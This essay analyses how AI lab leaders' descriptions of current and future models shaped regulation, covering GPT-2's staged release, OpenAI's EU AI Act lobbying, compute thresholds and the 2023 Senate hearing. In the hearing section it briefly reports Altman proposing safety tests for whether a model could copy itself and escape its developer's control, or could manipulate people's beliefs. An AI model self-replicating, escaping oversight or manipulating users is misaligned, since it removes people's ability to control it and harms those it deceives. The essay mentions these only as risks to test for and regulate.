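# How AI Lab Leaders' Descriptions of Current Models Affect the Urgency and Scope of Regulation

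## How a description of today's AI can affect the rules made for it

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, know more about those models than the lawmakers who might regulate them, so what the labs' leaders say informs policy. Since 2019, they have often said that the models people can use now are limited and that far stronger ones will arrive within a few years. A legislator could conclude from the first claim that rules can wait or can exempt current models, and from the second that a legislature that needs years to pass a law should already have started.

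Five leaders matter most here. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and heads what is now Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Elon Musk runs xAI, now part of SpaceX.

### The two-part message and its exceptions

Altman has been the bluntest about current models' flaws. When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, he called it "still flawed, still limited" (Fortune, 2023). In April 2024 he told a Stanford audience that ChatGPT was "mildly embarrassing at best" and that GPT-4 was "the dumbest model" they would ever have to use again (Stanford eCorner, *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?*, 2024). In the same answer he said that OpenAI was making artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual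 work, though each speaker defines it a little differently.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that current systems could fill in some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". He called these the "first, nascent signs of risk" and expected a substantial risk within two to three years that AI could fill in all the missing steps. Similarly, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) that AI's improvement of itself was "slow for now" and that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, was "now in sight". In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis called today's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI, which he expects around 2030.

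The pattern breaks when leaders have a product to sell. In August 2025 the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quoted Altman as saying that GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert", and OpenAI promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). The more modest assessment came from a competitor, Hassabis, who said a few weeks later that talk of "PhD intelligences" was "nonsense", as Futurism reported. According to Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as "nonsense"*, he put general intelligence five to ten years away because present systems could not keep learning. Eight months later he told Axios that it might come as early as 2029. Testing the effect of a leader's message therefore requires knowing its date, the product involved and the audience.

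### Three possible effects

Descriptions of today's AI can affect regulatory urgency, meaning how soon lawmakers think binding rules are necessary. The two halves of the message have opposite effects on urgency, so the result depends on which half the listener remembers. Hassabis has indicated that he wants governments to remember the half that increases urgency. He told Axios that he had picked "a little bit provocative" terms, including the "foothills of the singularity", partly to make governments and economists prepare faster.

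Another effect is on scope, the set of models, companies or uses that a rule covers. Amodei's testimony sorted AI's dangers into short-term ones such as bias and privacy, medium-term ones two to three years off, and long-term ones. He asked senators to focus most on the medium-term dangers and to set policy for where the technology would be. This is framing, which means choosing which facts to stress and so affecting which response seems fitting, even if all the facts are true. A frame centred on the future can still come with proposals that cover present products. In the same testimony, Amodei suggested that Congress mandate safety tests "for all models".

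Lab leaders' descriptions of AI may also change what the public believes, and elected lawmakers pay attention to public opinion. The measure here is calibration, or how well beliefs match what turns out to be true. People who hear "mildly embarrassing" may underrate a tool they already use, while people who hear "PhD-level" may trust it too much. In a May 2026 interview at Stanford's business school, published in June (McDowell, 2026), Hassabis complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" in their pronouncements. Altman, who thinks products teach better than speeches, told the Stanford audience that "AI and surprise don't go well together" and that releasing imperfect models step by step gives "our leaders and institutions time to react".

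### Why the timing is hard

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described the underlying problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but cannot foresee its harms well enough to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car (Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). Its design would have been easy to change in 1908, but nobody could have predicted smog or the trouble with leaded gasoline. By the time the damage was plain, too much else depended on cars as they were. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also describes political resistance from groups that form around a technology and obstruct control because they have an interest in its continuing.

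The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The two-part message bears directly on the early half of Collingridge's dilemma because it offers lawmakers a forecast. Amodei told the Senate that progress was predictable and gave growth rates to show it. Collingridge would have distrusted the forecast, because he thought early prediction was hopeless. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and undo cheaply. Croy objects that the ability to correct course costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. He adds that the effects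 of most technologies are neither completely unknown nor fully known. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to predict than those of a car in 1908.

Croy seems right about this. Lawmakers have to rely on forecasts, and the people with the best data for making them also have the largest stake in the outcome. Altman's step-by-step release of models reveals harms while the models are still changing, but it also gives the models many users sooner, which would make a strict rule harder to impose. By the launch of GPT-5, according to PBS, Altman was claiming 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT.

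Some proposals try to make the rules correctable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, warns that early choices have lasting effects. It advises lawmakers to build in ways to revise a rule's cut-off points or replace the measure they are based on. Hassabis, in the Stanford interview, called two-year-old AI regulation "ancient history" and asked for "dynamic" rules, "probably informed by the leading labs". His approach would keep rules somewhat more up to date, but it would also give the companies' descriptions of their own models a permanent place in rule-making.

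### How a rule separates present models from future ones

A law for "frontier models" needs to define them, and the usual definition is ambiguous because it can mean models *at* the best existing level of capability or only those *beyond* it. Bommasani and colleagues mean the former, and list models already in use in March 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. In his 2023 answer to the Senate, which AI Impacts (2023) reproduces, Altman backed licences for "future generations" of the most capable models.

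Lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold to decide which models to regulate. Compute is measured here as the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends this measure as an indirect but practical stand-in for risk, because regulators can count it and act on it early. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required reports from developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, until President Trump revoked the order.

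Amodei told the Senate that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, while chip speed doubled every one to two years. Together, these rates imply that the total computation used to train a model grows by a factor of about 2.8 to 10 a year, if training runs last equally long. Raising a computation threshold tenfold would then delay when models reach it by between one year and a little over two.

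Amodei also estimated that algorithms become about twice as efficient each year, so a developer could reach the same ability with half the computation a year later. Models below a fixed compute threshold would therefore become more capable every year. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a capability requiring 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a system that answers in one pass may require only 10<sup>24</sup> in a system that reasons at length or tries many answers. Neither the European nor the American threshold counts the computation used to produce answers. The paper concludes that compute is useful mainly as a first filter.

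The alternative is a capability threshold, which applies once tests show that a model has a given level of ability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use such thresholds in their own safety policies to trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release. A government could require pre-release approval from an official body for any model that reaches the threshold. Under a compute threshold, descriptions of current models matter most when lawmakers choose the number, because deciding which models it covers is then largely arithmetic. A capability threshold requires somebody to judge each new model, so a company can escape the rule by persuading the judge that its model's abilities are modest.

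### Four readings of the message

The simplest explanation is that the leaders mean what they say. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that GPT-4 "kind of sucks" and that "it is our job to live a few years in the future", as Quartz reported. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, points out that Altman and Amodei were worrying in public about runaway AI in the 2010s, before either was selling a chatbot. Amodei also told senators that strict testing might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome", even though a slowdown could hurt his own company.

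A less generous view is that the message protects present products by moving attention to later ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a version of this charge and replies that the strategy would be risky, since frightened policymakers would probably regulate more now. That is a good answer to the claim that companies talk about catastrophe merely as a distraction, but it is weaker against a company that asks for rules starting just above its current model, because that company can raise alarm about future models while keeping its present one exempt.

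The message can also be promotion. Criticizing GPT-4 was a way to advertise GPT-5, and in response to Fridman's question, Altman said how much more the next model excited him. PBS noted that OpenAI was trying to raise huge sums when GPT-5 came out, and Hassabis has suggested that "raising money" may be behind some of his peers' messaging. Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, promises superintelligence "in the next few years" and then describes what Meta is building with it. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* called the future he describes "primarily good for Meta".

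Finally, leaders may want rules that burden their rivals. Licences and audits cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. If a regulator ends up shielding incumbents in this way, that is regulatory capture, in which rules serve the industry instead of the public. Zuckerberg has said that Meta does not depend on selling access to its models, so giving its Llama models away does not hurt its revenue "like it does for closed providers" (Fortune, 2025). If leaders do want to burden their rivals, closed providers would be expected to favour strict licensing and Meta to resist it. However, a high compute threshold does not fit this theory well, because it exempts small firms and applies to the leading ones.

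More than one reading can be true of the same person. The readings lead to different predictions about conduct the public rarely sees and about what happens when the promised models arrive.

| Reading | Private lobbying | Once models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere forecast | The company asks for what its leader asks for in public, even at a cost to itself | The leader stops calling current models modest and accepts rules for them |
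| Protection of present products | The company seeks delay, exemptions for models on sale, or preemption (federal law that blocks state law) | The leader still wants rules only for "future" models, and the line moves up with each release |
| Promotion | The company puts little effort into the detail of safety rules | The leader praises the new model and runs down the old one |
| Burden on rivals | The company backs licences and audits and opposes exemptions for small or open developers | The company pushes for tighter rules as competitors catch up |

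Public statements are much easier to study than private lobbying. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) scored the published texts of seven leading AI executives for a strongly pro-technology outlook. Five moved towards that outlook over time, and four of those five also became less balanced. The paper notes that these scores cannot explain the motives behind the change.

### What would count as influence

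A law passed after a lab leader's speech may not have been influenced by it. Evidence that lawmakers repeated a leader's claim is the easiest to find, but it is weak on its own. Amodei testified in July 2023 beside the professors Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the same public statement about AI's long-term dangers, so a senator who later repeated the warning could have taken it from any of them. Some senators also differed from the leaders on timing. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, opened that hearing by saying of AI, "It's not even the future. It's here and now", according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* reports that Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, also based his sense of urgency on the new generative AI.

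Legal text is better evidence that a company's description influenced the rules, particularly where a bill borrows the company's wording or sets its threshold just above the strongest model in use. Even then, the drafters may have had their own reasons, such as wanting a numerical threshold that officials can check. The evidence is stronger if the company made its proposal first and the drafters cited it.

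The best test is to compare cases where leaders' messages differed. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown, while Zuckerberg said that each lab should set its own pace. Messages also change over time, and if lawmakers act the same way whether executives call current models feeble or dangerous, the descriptions probably had little effect. But the models change along with the messages. Hassabis told Axios that Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, was "probably a good warning shot" because it had shown how unprepared governments and businesses were. A government that tightened its rules after Mythos could have been reacting to the model, to the executives or to both.

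## 2019 to early 2023: GPT-2 is withheld, GPT-3 is defended in Brussels and ChatGPT is called limited

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. GPT-2 predicts the next word in a text, so it can continue any passage a user gives it. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), by seven OpenAI staff members including Dario Amodei and the policy director Jack Clark, announced that the lab would release only a much smaller version.

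### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

The announcement listed the misuses that OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. It also said that GPT-2 usually needed a few tries to produce a good passage and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It suggested only that governments monitor AI's effects and capabilities more systematically and that politicians consider penalties for misuse. In June 2019 OpenAI testified in Congress about synthetic media, including machine-written text.

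Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, and others called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Other critics, including the digital-rights group EFF, objected that journalists had seen the full model before researchers could. According to a post on the Approximately Correct blog, OpenAI's worry might be sincere, but it was unclear what secrecy could achieve, since dozens of other labs could have produced similar work within a month or two.

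OpenAI replied that it had never claimed to know that GPT-2 was dangerous. According to The Next Web, its representatives said they weren't sure the model was safe and were worried about text generators in general. The same article faulted OpenAI for sending journalists an email that mixed news of one model with the ethics of releasing such models at all. Headlines then called GPT-2 "too dangerous", a stronger claim than the lab had made. Clark defended OpenAI in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) by arguing that people who hope to build AGI will need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create the first ones.

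The lab released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and it looked for misuse in the meantime. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. The team found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse. Those people showed little technical skill, and their interest had declined by mid-May. The team attributed that interest to the press coverage, so the alarm about GPT-2 may have drawn the attention of would-be abusers.

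Experiments by outside partners gave more reason for concern. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected some of GPT-2's best output. A centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

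These findings showed that people could misuse GPT-2 but included no evidence that many were doing so. They don't show whether the caution was necessary, because the full model was not public during the nine months of monitoring, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals. The critics were right that secrecy would not contain the technology, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. But OpenAI had predicted this in February and said that it mainly wanted to give others time to discuss the implications.

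In a March 2025 post on safety, OpenAI distanced itself from the decision, citing GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" relative to a system's apparent power. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports the response of Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later led OpenAI's policy research. Brundage accused the company of rewriting history and said that many security experts had thanked it at the time. He feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution, so that a company would keep releasing models until someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Clark, by then at Anthropic, had looked back on the episode in a 2024 essay. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, takes from it the point that someone can be right about a coming danger and still be unable to predict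 when it will arrive.

Warnings about current models are easy to check, and critics checked the one about GPT-2 within months. Lab leaders later said the danger lay in future models, perhaps partly because such warnings carry less risk for the speaker. But OpenAI was also starting to sell products, and that alone could explain the change.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

By 2022 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a much larger successor, and the European Union was drafting its AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had based its 2021 proposal on the risks of particular uses. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) explains that the Commission asked whether both the sector and the intended use of a system involved significant risk. This fitted GPT-3 badly, because the same model could write poetry or screen job applicants. In spring 2022, lawmakers in the European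 Parliament and the French presidency of the Council, which represents national governments, proposed amendments to deal with such general-purpose systems.

OpenAI wanted to avoid "high-risk" status for its models. A provider of a high-risk system would have had to manage its risks, keep it secure and traceable, explain it to users and arrange human oversight. The system would also have needed a formal check that it met these requirements, called a conformity assessment, and another after every "substantial modification".

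Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and raised their concern that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September OpenAI followed up with a seven-page white paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company argued, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI was attributing the risk to how customers used GPT-3 more than claiming that the model was weak. It said it would let a customer use GPT-3 to suggest wording for a job advertisement but not to decide who was eligible for the job. OpenAI could enforce such limits because customers reached the model through its servers, where it could review them and cut off abusers.

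OpenAI asked for four changes in its white paper. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published the white paper in TIME and compared it with the version of the Act that Parliament approved in June 2023, before negotiations with the Council and Commission.

| Provision in the 2022 drafts | What OpenAI wanted | Parliament's version, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose provider that forbids high-risk uses is exempt, unless it has reason to expect misuse | An exemption for providers that forbid such uses, check for misuse and take reasonable steps against it | General-purpose systems are not inherently high-risk; powerful "foundation models" get a shorter list of duties |
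| Systems are high-risk if their output could falsely pass as human-written or authentic | No such category; rely on the duty to tell people that content is AI-generated | The category is gone |
| A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment | No new assessment for changes that improve safety | Perrigo reports no matching change |
| Many uses in hiring and education are high-risk | Cover only uses that materially affect a person's opportunities | An exemption covers systems that merely assist human decisions |

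Some of these requests had merit. OpenAI pointed out that a provider could keep the first exemption by never looking for misuse, since it would then have no reason to expect any. It also supported a fast process for adding uses to the high-risk list, because it expected AI's growing abilities to create new ones. But its proposed replacement for the misuse clause would have made the exemption depend largely on precautions the provider chose for itself.

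The request to drop the category for human-like content is the most striking, because OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 over its ability to produce such content. The company could fairly answer that it could now supervise its customers, whereas anyone can use a downloaded model unsupervised. Even so, it no longer treated this ability as grounds for withholding a model, and argued instead that labels and its own safeguards were enough.

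### How much influence the white paper had

When Perrigo's article appeared, Altman had just spent a month touring world capitals and calling for AI regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that policymakers had asked for the company's views and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since the draft the white paper addressed. The spokesperson also said OpenAI supported the separate category for foundation models. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who reviewed the white paper for TIME, said, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now summed up OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate".

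The public and private statements did differ, but slightly less sharply than the article suggests, since OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before Altman's tour. The company still had objections in May 2023, when Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He later said that it had no plans to leave.

Like OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had argued that the heaviest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use, not on those that build general-purpose systems. The US government told the EU much the same in October 2022, warning that risk-management duties for every general-purpose provider would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). Parliament could therefore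 easily have reached the same result if OpenAI had stayed silent.

The order of events is also evidence against the white paper having had a large effect. The Council's version at the end of 2022 still called for regulating general-purpose systems like high-risk ones if they could become part of a high-risk system, according to *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly* (Meyer, 2023). That draft should have been gentler on general-purpose models if the white paper had persuaded officials. The favourable change in Parliament came later, when *AI Act* (Table.Media, 2023) reported in April 2023 that negotiators had deleted the entry that made general-purpose systems high-risk in themselves.

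ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that its popularity surprised EU legislators. Seeing millions of people adopt a general-purpose chatbot gave lawmakers their own reason to write separate rules for such systems, and the final Act of 2024 kept a separate set.

The strongest evidence of OpenAI's influence is the exemption in hiring and education. Leufer said that it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", and it matches OpenAI's detailed request about uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. However, no published record shows an official citing the white paper as the reason for a change. The documents therefore prove that OpenAI sought lighter rules for a model it was already selling, as predicted by the theory that companies protect their current products. They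 are much weaker evidence that its efforts produced those rules.

### Altman on ChatGPT and GPT-4

On 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched, Altman warned of "a lot of limitations" but also promised future systems that would carry out tasks and eventually discover new knowledge. In December, after a week and a half of intense publicity, he called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and said its successes made it look better than it was. VentureBeat quoted him as adding that it was a mistake to rely on it "for anything important right now".

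In February 2023 Altman turned from the reliability of AI tools to their danger. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over ‘potentially scary’ A.I. tools*, quotes his tweet that current tools "aren't very scary", that potentially scary ones might not be far off, and that regulation "will be critical and will take time to figure out". Lab leaders would repeat this argument for years.

His announcement of GPT-4 on 14 March was similarly mixed. He called the model flawed and limited, and said that it seemed "more impressive on first use" than after longer use. He also called it OpenAI's "most capable and aligned model yet", where "aligned" roughly means that it behaves as people intend, and boasted that it could pass a bar exam. According to *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023), OpenAI reported that the model scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated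 bar exam, while the previous version had scored in the bottom 10%.

These statements were accurate warnings to users. ChatGPT mixed facts with nonsense, and the programming site Stack Overflow temporarily banned its answers because moderators could not keep up with the errors, as *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reports. GPT-4 still invented facts, though less often. A company that wanted only to sell its product would be unlikely to tell people not to trust it with anything important. The Decoder suspected "(false) modesty or clever expectation management" in the December remarks but agreed that they were true. The remarks could have been both accurate and a way to manage expectations, since Altman had already told people to expect disappointment from GPT-4, and low expectations make a good exam score more impressive.

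The case that Altman lowered concern rests mostly on the February tweet. Calling a product "limited" does not imply that it is "not very scary", because an unreliable product can do harm when people trust it. OpenAI told users to take "great care" with GPT-4 because its limitations created significant safety challenges. A lawmaker could have taken such limitations as a reason to regulate accuracy at once. Calling present tools not very scary suggested less need to regulate, which suited OpenAI, as it had recently asked the EU to regulate GPT-3 lightly.

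But Altman had also warned in January that if AI went badly it could be "lights-out for all of us", a remark quoted in the headline of a Fortune article by Bove (2023). Fortune (2023) described him as warning the public at least as much as Elon Musk was.

Altman had been calling ChatGPT limited in public for three months when he announced GPT-4, but European lawmakers do not appear to have relaxed. On the day of the announcement, the two members leading Parliament's work on the AI Act presented a plan that would have made OpenAI submit such models, including those already in use, to outside audits of their performance, predictability and safety. They must have drafted it before they saw his GPT-4 tweet, but his remarks about ChatGPT were already public. They might have proposed something stricter if he had called ChatGPT dangerous.

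## May to December 2023: what the Senate was told about GPT-4 and what senators took from it

On 16 May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, Altman testified before the US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. Its Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, called the hearing the first in a series meant to "write the rules of AI", according to the official transcript (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has long criticized the reliability of AI systems.

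Blumenthal, the chairman, opened the hearing by playing a speech he had never given. Software had cloned his voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Before Altman spoke, Blumenthal said that he expected people to look back on GPT-4 in a decade the way they now look back on the first clunky mobile phones, but that AI was already doing harm. He listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud by impersonation.

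### How Altman described GPT-4

Altman told the senators that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released "vastly outweigh the risks", and that government intervention would be critical as models became more powerful. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) supported the first claim with examples, including a tutoring program built on GPT-4, an app that describes surroundings to blind people, and a landscaper with dyslexia who believed that an AI email tool had helped him win a $260,000 contract. On the risks, Altman reported that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for prohibited content and was 40% more likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to produce factual content. He did not estimate the remaining harm, so senators could not check whether the benefits "vastly" outweighed the risks.

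Altman also compared current models to autocomplete on a phone, "but on a much larger and more complex scale". The comparison fairly describes how the models work but is a poor guide to what they can do. In the same document, he reported that an outside group had tested whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own, and that OpenAI was developing tests for abilities that could threaten national security. No senator repeated the comparison at the hearing.

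Altman's other description had more effect, though perhaps not the one he wanted. He told Blumenthal to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and said that people had a lot of control over how they used it. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, drew a conclusion about liability from the word "tool". He pointed out that people can sue the maker of a faulty ladder and that ladders have to meet standards. He wanted an agency that could license AI tools and revoke those licences. Calling GPT-4 a tool may have made it sound less frightening, but it also made it sound like a product that governments ordinarily regulate.

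### The question about Altman's worst fear

Blumenthal quoted an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare", and asked what Altman's was. Altman answered about jobs, saying that GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs", that it would still automate some jobs away entirely, and that better ones would replace them.

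After giving his own views on employment, Marcus told the senators that he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". When Blumenthal let Altman respond, he said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways, but he did not mention extinction.

Blumenthal took Altman's statement about humanity's continued existence as a worry about employment, though it is hard to read that way. Altman did not correct him, and then gave a vague answer of his own. If Altman had come to frighten senators, either to promote his company or to win rules that would burden its rivals, he missed a good opportunity. His answer fits better with a wish to keep the discussion of his current product calm, though it could also have been ordinary caution from a witness under oath.

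Altman was more direct with John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that somebody might use AI "to kill all of us" and to name the rules they would make. Altman said he would create a licensing agency, require independent audits and make models pass safety tests before release. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's control.

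Blumenthal, the chairman, had also spoken to Altman in private. At the end of the hearing he referred to those talks and said that the danger from more capable systems "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". He had therefore probably heard more about future risks than the transcript shows. Marcus, who had argued that morning for tighter control of companies like OpenAI, said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to anyone sitting next to him.

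### Licences for future models

In his opening statement Altman suggested licences and tests for models "above a threshold of capabilities", but he did not say whether GPT-4 was above it. He clarified this later in an exchange with Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, who asked about a faked picture of Donald Trump's arrest that had spread online. Altman recommended a rule that generated images carry a label. Hirono replied that such a rule did not need "an entire licensing scheme". Altman agreed, and said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but would become necessary as the field moved towards AGI, which "may take a long time". Hirono said she agreed, because AGI could cause major harms.

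This is the clearest case of a senator accepting Altman's division between present and future models, but Hirono had supplied part of it herself. She had said that one present harm could be handled without licences, and Altman extended her point to everything current models could do. That doesn't follow, since labelling a picture doesn't stop a chatbot from giving bad medical advice. Hirono also didn't conclude that current models needed little regulation. A few minutes later she told Montgomery that Congress would have to do "a heck of a lot more" than regulate particular uses, because the same system can write a joke or help with election fraud.

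Altman gave other senators broader answers. When Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should need licences, Altman said yes, and that OpenAI had been calling for this. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said that nobody should build an AI system without a licence, just as nobody should build a nuclear reactor without one, Altman called it "a great analogy". He did not tell either man that GPT-4 would be exempt. A senator who had missed the exchange with Hirono could easily have left believing that OpenAI wanted to require licences for the models it was already selling.

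Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Altman to define the scope of a law. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, but he preferred a capability threshold because it would be more accurate. Asked for examples, he suggested covering a model that could help create new biological agents, or one that could "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs". GPT-4 might already have met the second description. That morning, Altman had told Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, that the ability of these models to manipulate and persuade was one of his "areas of greatest concern", with an election coming the next year. Marcus had cited early research, not yet peer reviewed, in which language models that expressed opinions changed users' views.

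Altman was improvising at Ossoff's insistence, so the conflict with his answer to Hirono may have been accidental. The conflict still shows how much depended on where lawmakers set the threshold.

Five weeks later, in his written answers to the senators, *Questions for the Record* (2023), Altman supported licences for "future generations" of the most capable models, which he described as likely to surpass models "previously shown to be safe". The phrase implies that GPT-4 had already been shown to be safe, although OpenAI itself had decided what counted as safe enough, with help from outside testers. It also sets a baseline that rises with each release. Once OpenAI had shown GPT-5 to be safe by its own standards, only models more capable than GPT-5 would need a licence.

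### The harms senators asked about

Most of the senators focused on AI that already existed. Amy Klobuchar's office had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota, and the tweet it wrote directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Marsha Blackburn, from Tennessee, wanted musicians to control whether companies trained AI on their songs. Alex Padilla asked about bias and about languages other than English. Ossoff warned that senators would "look very harshly" on technology that harmed children. Near the end, Hawley listed risks he saw in AI "even in its current form": lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to free elections.

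Altman did not move senators' attention away from GPT-4, if that was his aim. He observed that the hearing had been mostly about "current risks", said he was glad of that, and asked senators to spend time on more capable systems as well.

Much of the senators' urgency came from regret over social media. Dick Durbin, the Democrat who chaired the full committee, recalled that Congress had given online platforms broad protection from lawsuits under Section 230, and he disliked the results. Blumenthal, Graham, Padilla and Chris Coons of Delaware also said Congress should not repeat its failure on social media. They would have had this reason to act quickly whatever Altman said about GPT-4.

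The companies' requests for regulation surprised Durbin, who could not remember large corporations coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again", but doubted that Congress could respond quickly or with enough expertise.

### Two other proposals for present models

Montgomery explained IBM's willingness by saying that trust was the company's "license to operate". She asked Congress for what IBM called precision regulation, or rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Lawmakers would define the riskiest uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, publish assessments of bias and other effects. Her approach would have covered existing models immediately because it did not depend on a model's capabilities.

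IBM's Montgomery resisted a new agency, partly because she did not want to delay action on "real risks right now" when existing regulators could already act. Graham said scornfully that he could not understand how anyone could oppose an agency for perhaps the most transformative technology ever. Coons objected that the existing agencies lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. IBM had a commercial interest in her position, since it sold AI to businesses and had no mass-market chatbot. But she was also the only company witness who put present harms first.

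Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, modelled on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines. He told Kennedy that "somebody has to have their eyeballs on" any product before it reaches 100 million people. He also wanted an agency that could recall products after release. A review threshold based on the number of users would have covered ChatGPT while leaving researchers free to experiment on a smaller scale.

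Marcus had a lower opinion of GPT-4 than Altman did. He thought that AGI might be 50 years away and that current systems reasoned poorly and made things up. Altman himself called them "relatively weak and deeply imperfect", but he gave that as a reason to release them, so that people and governments could learn about AI while the stakes were low. Marcus thought the same weakness made them dangerous, because millions of people were relying on their answers. They therefore disagreed about what the government should do, even though both considered the models limited.

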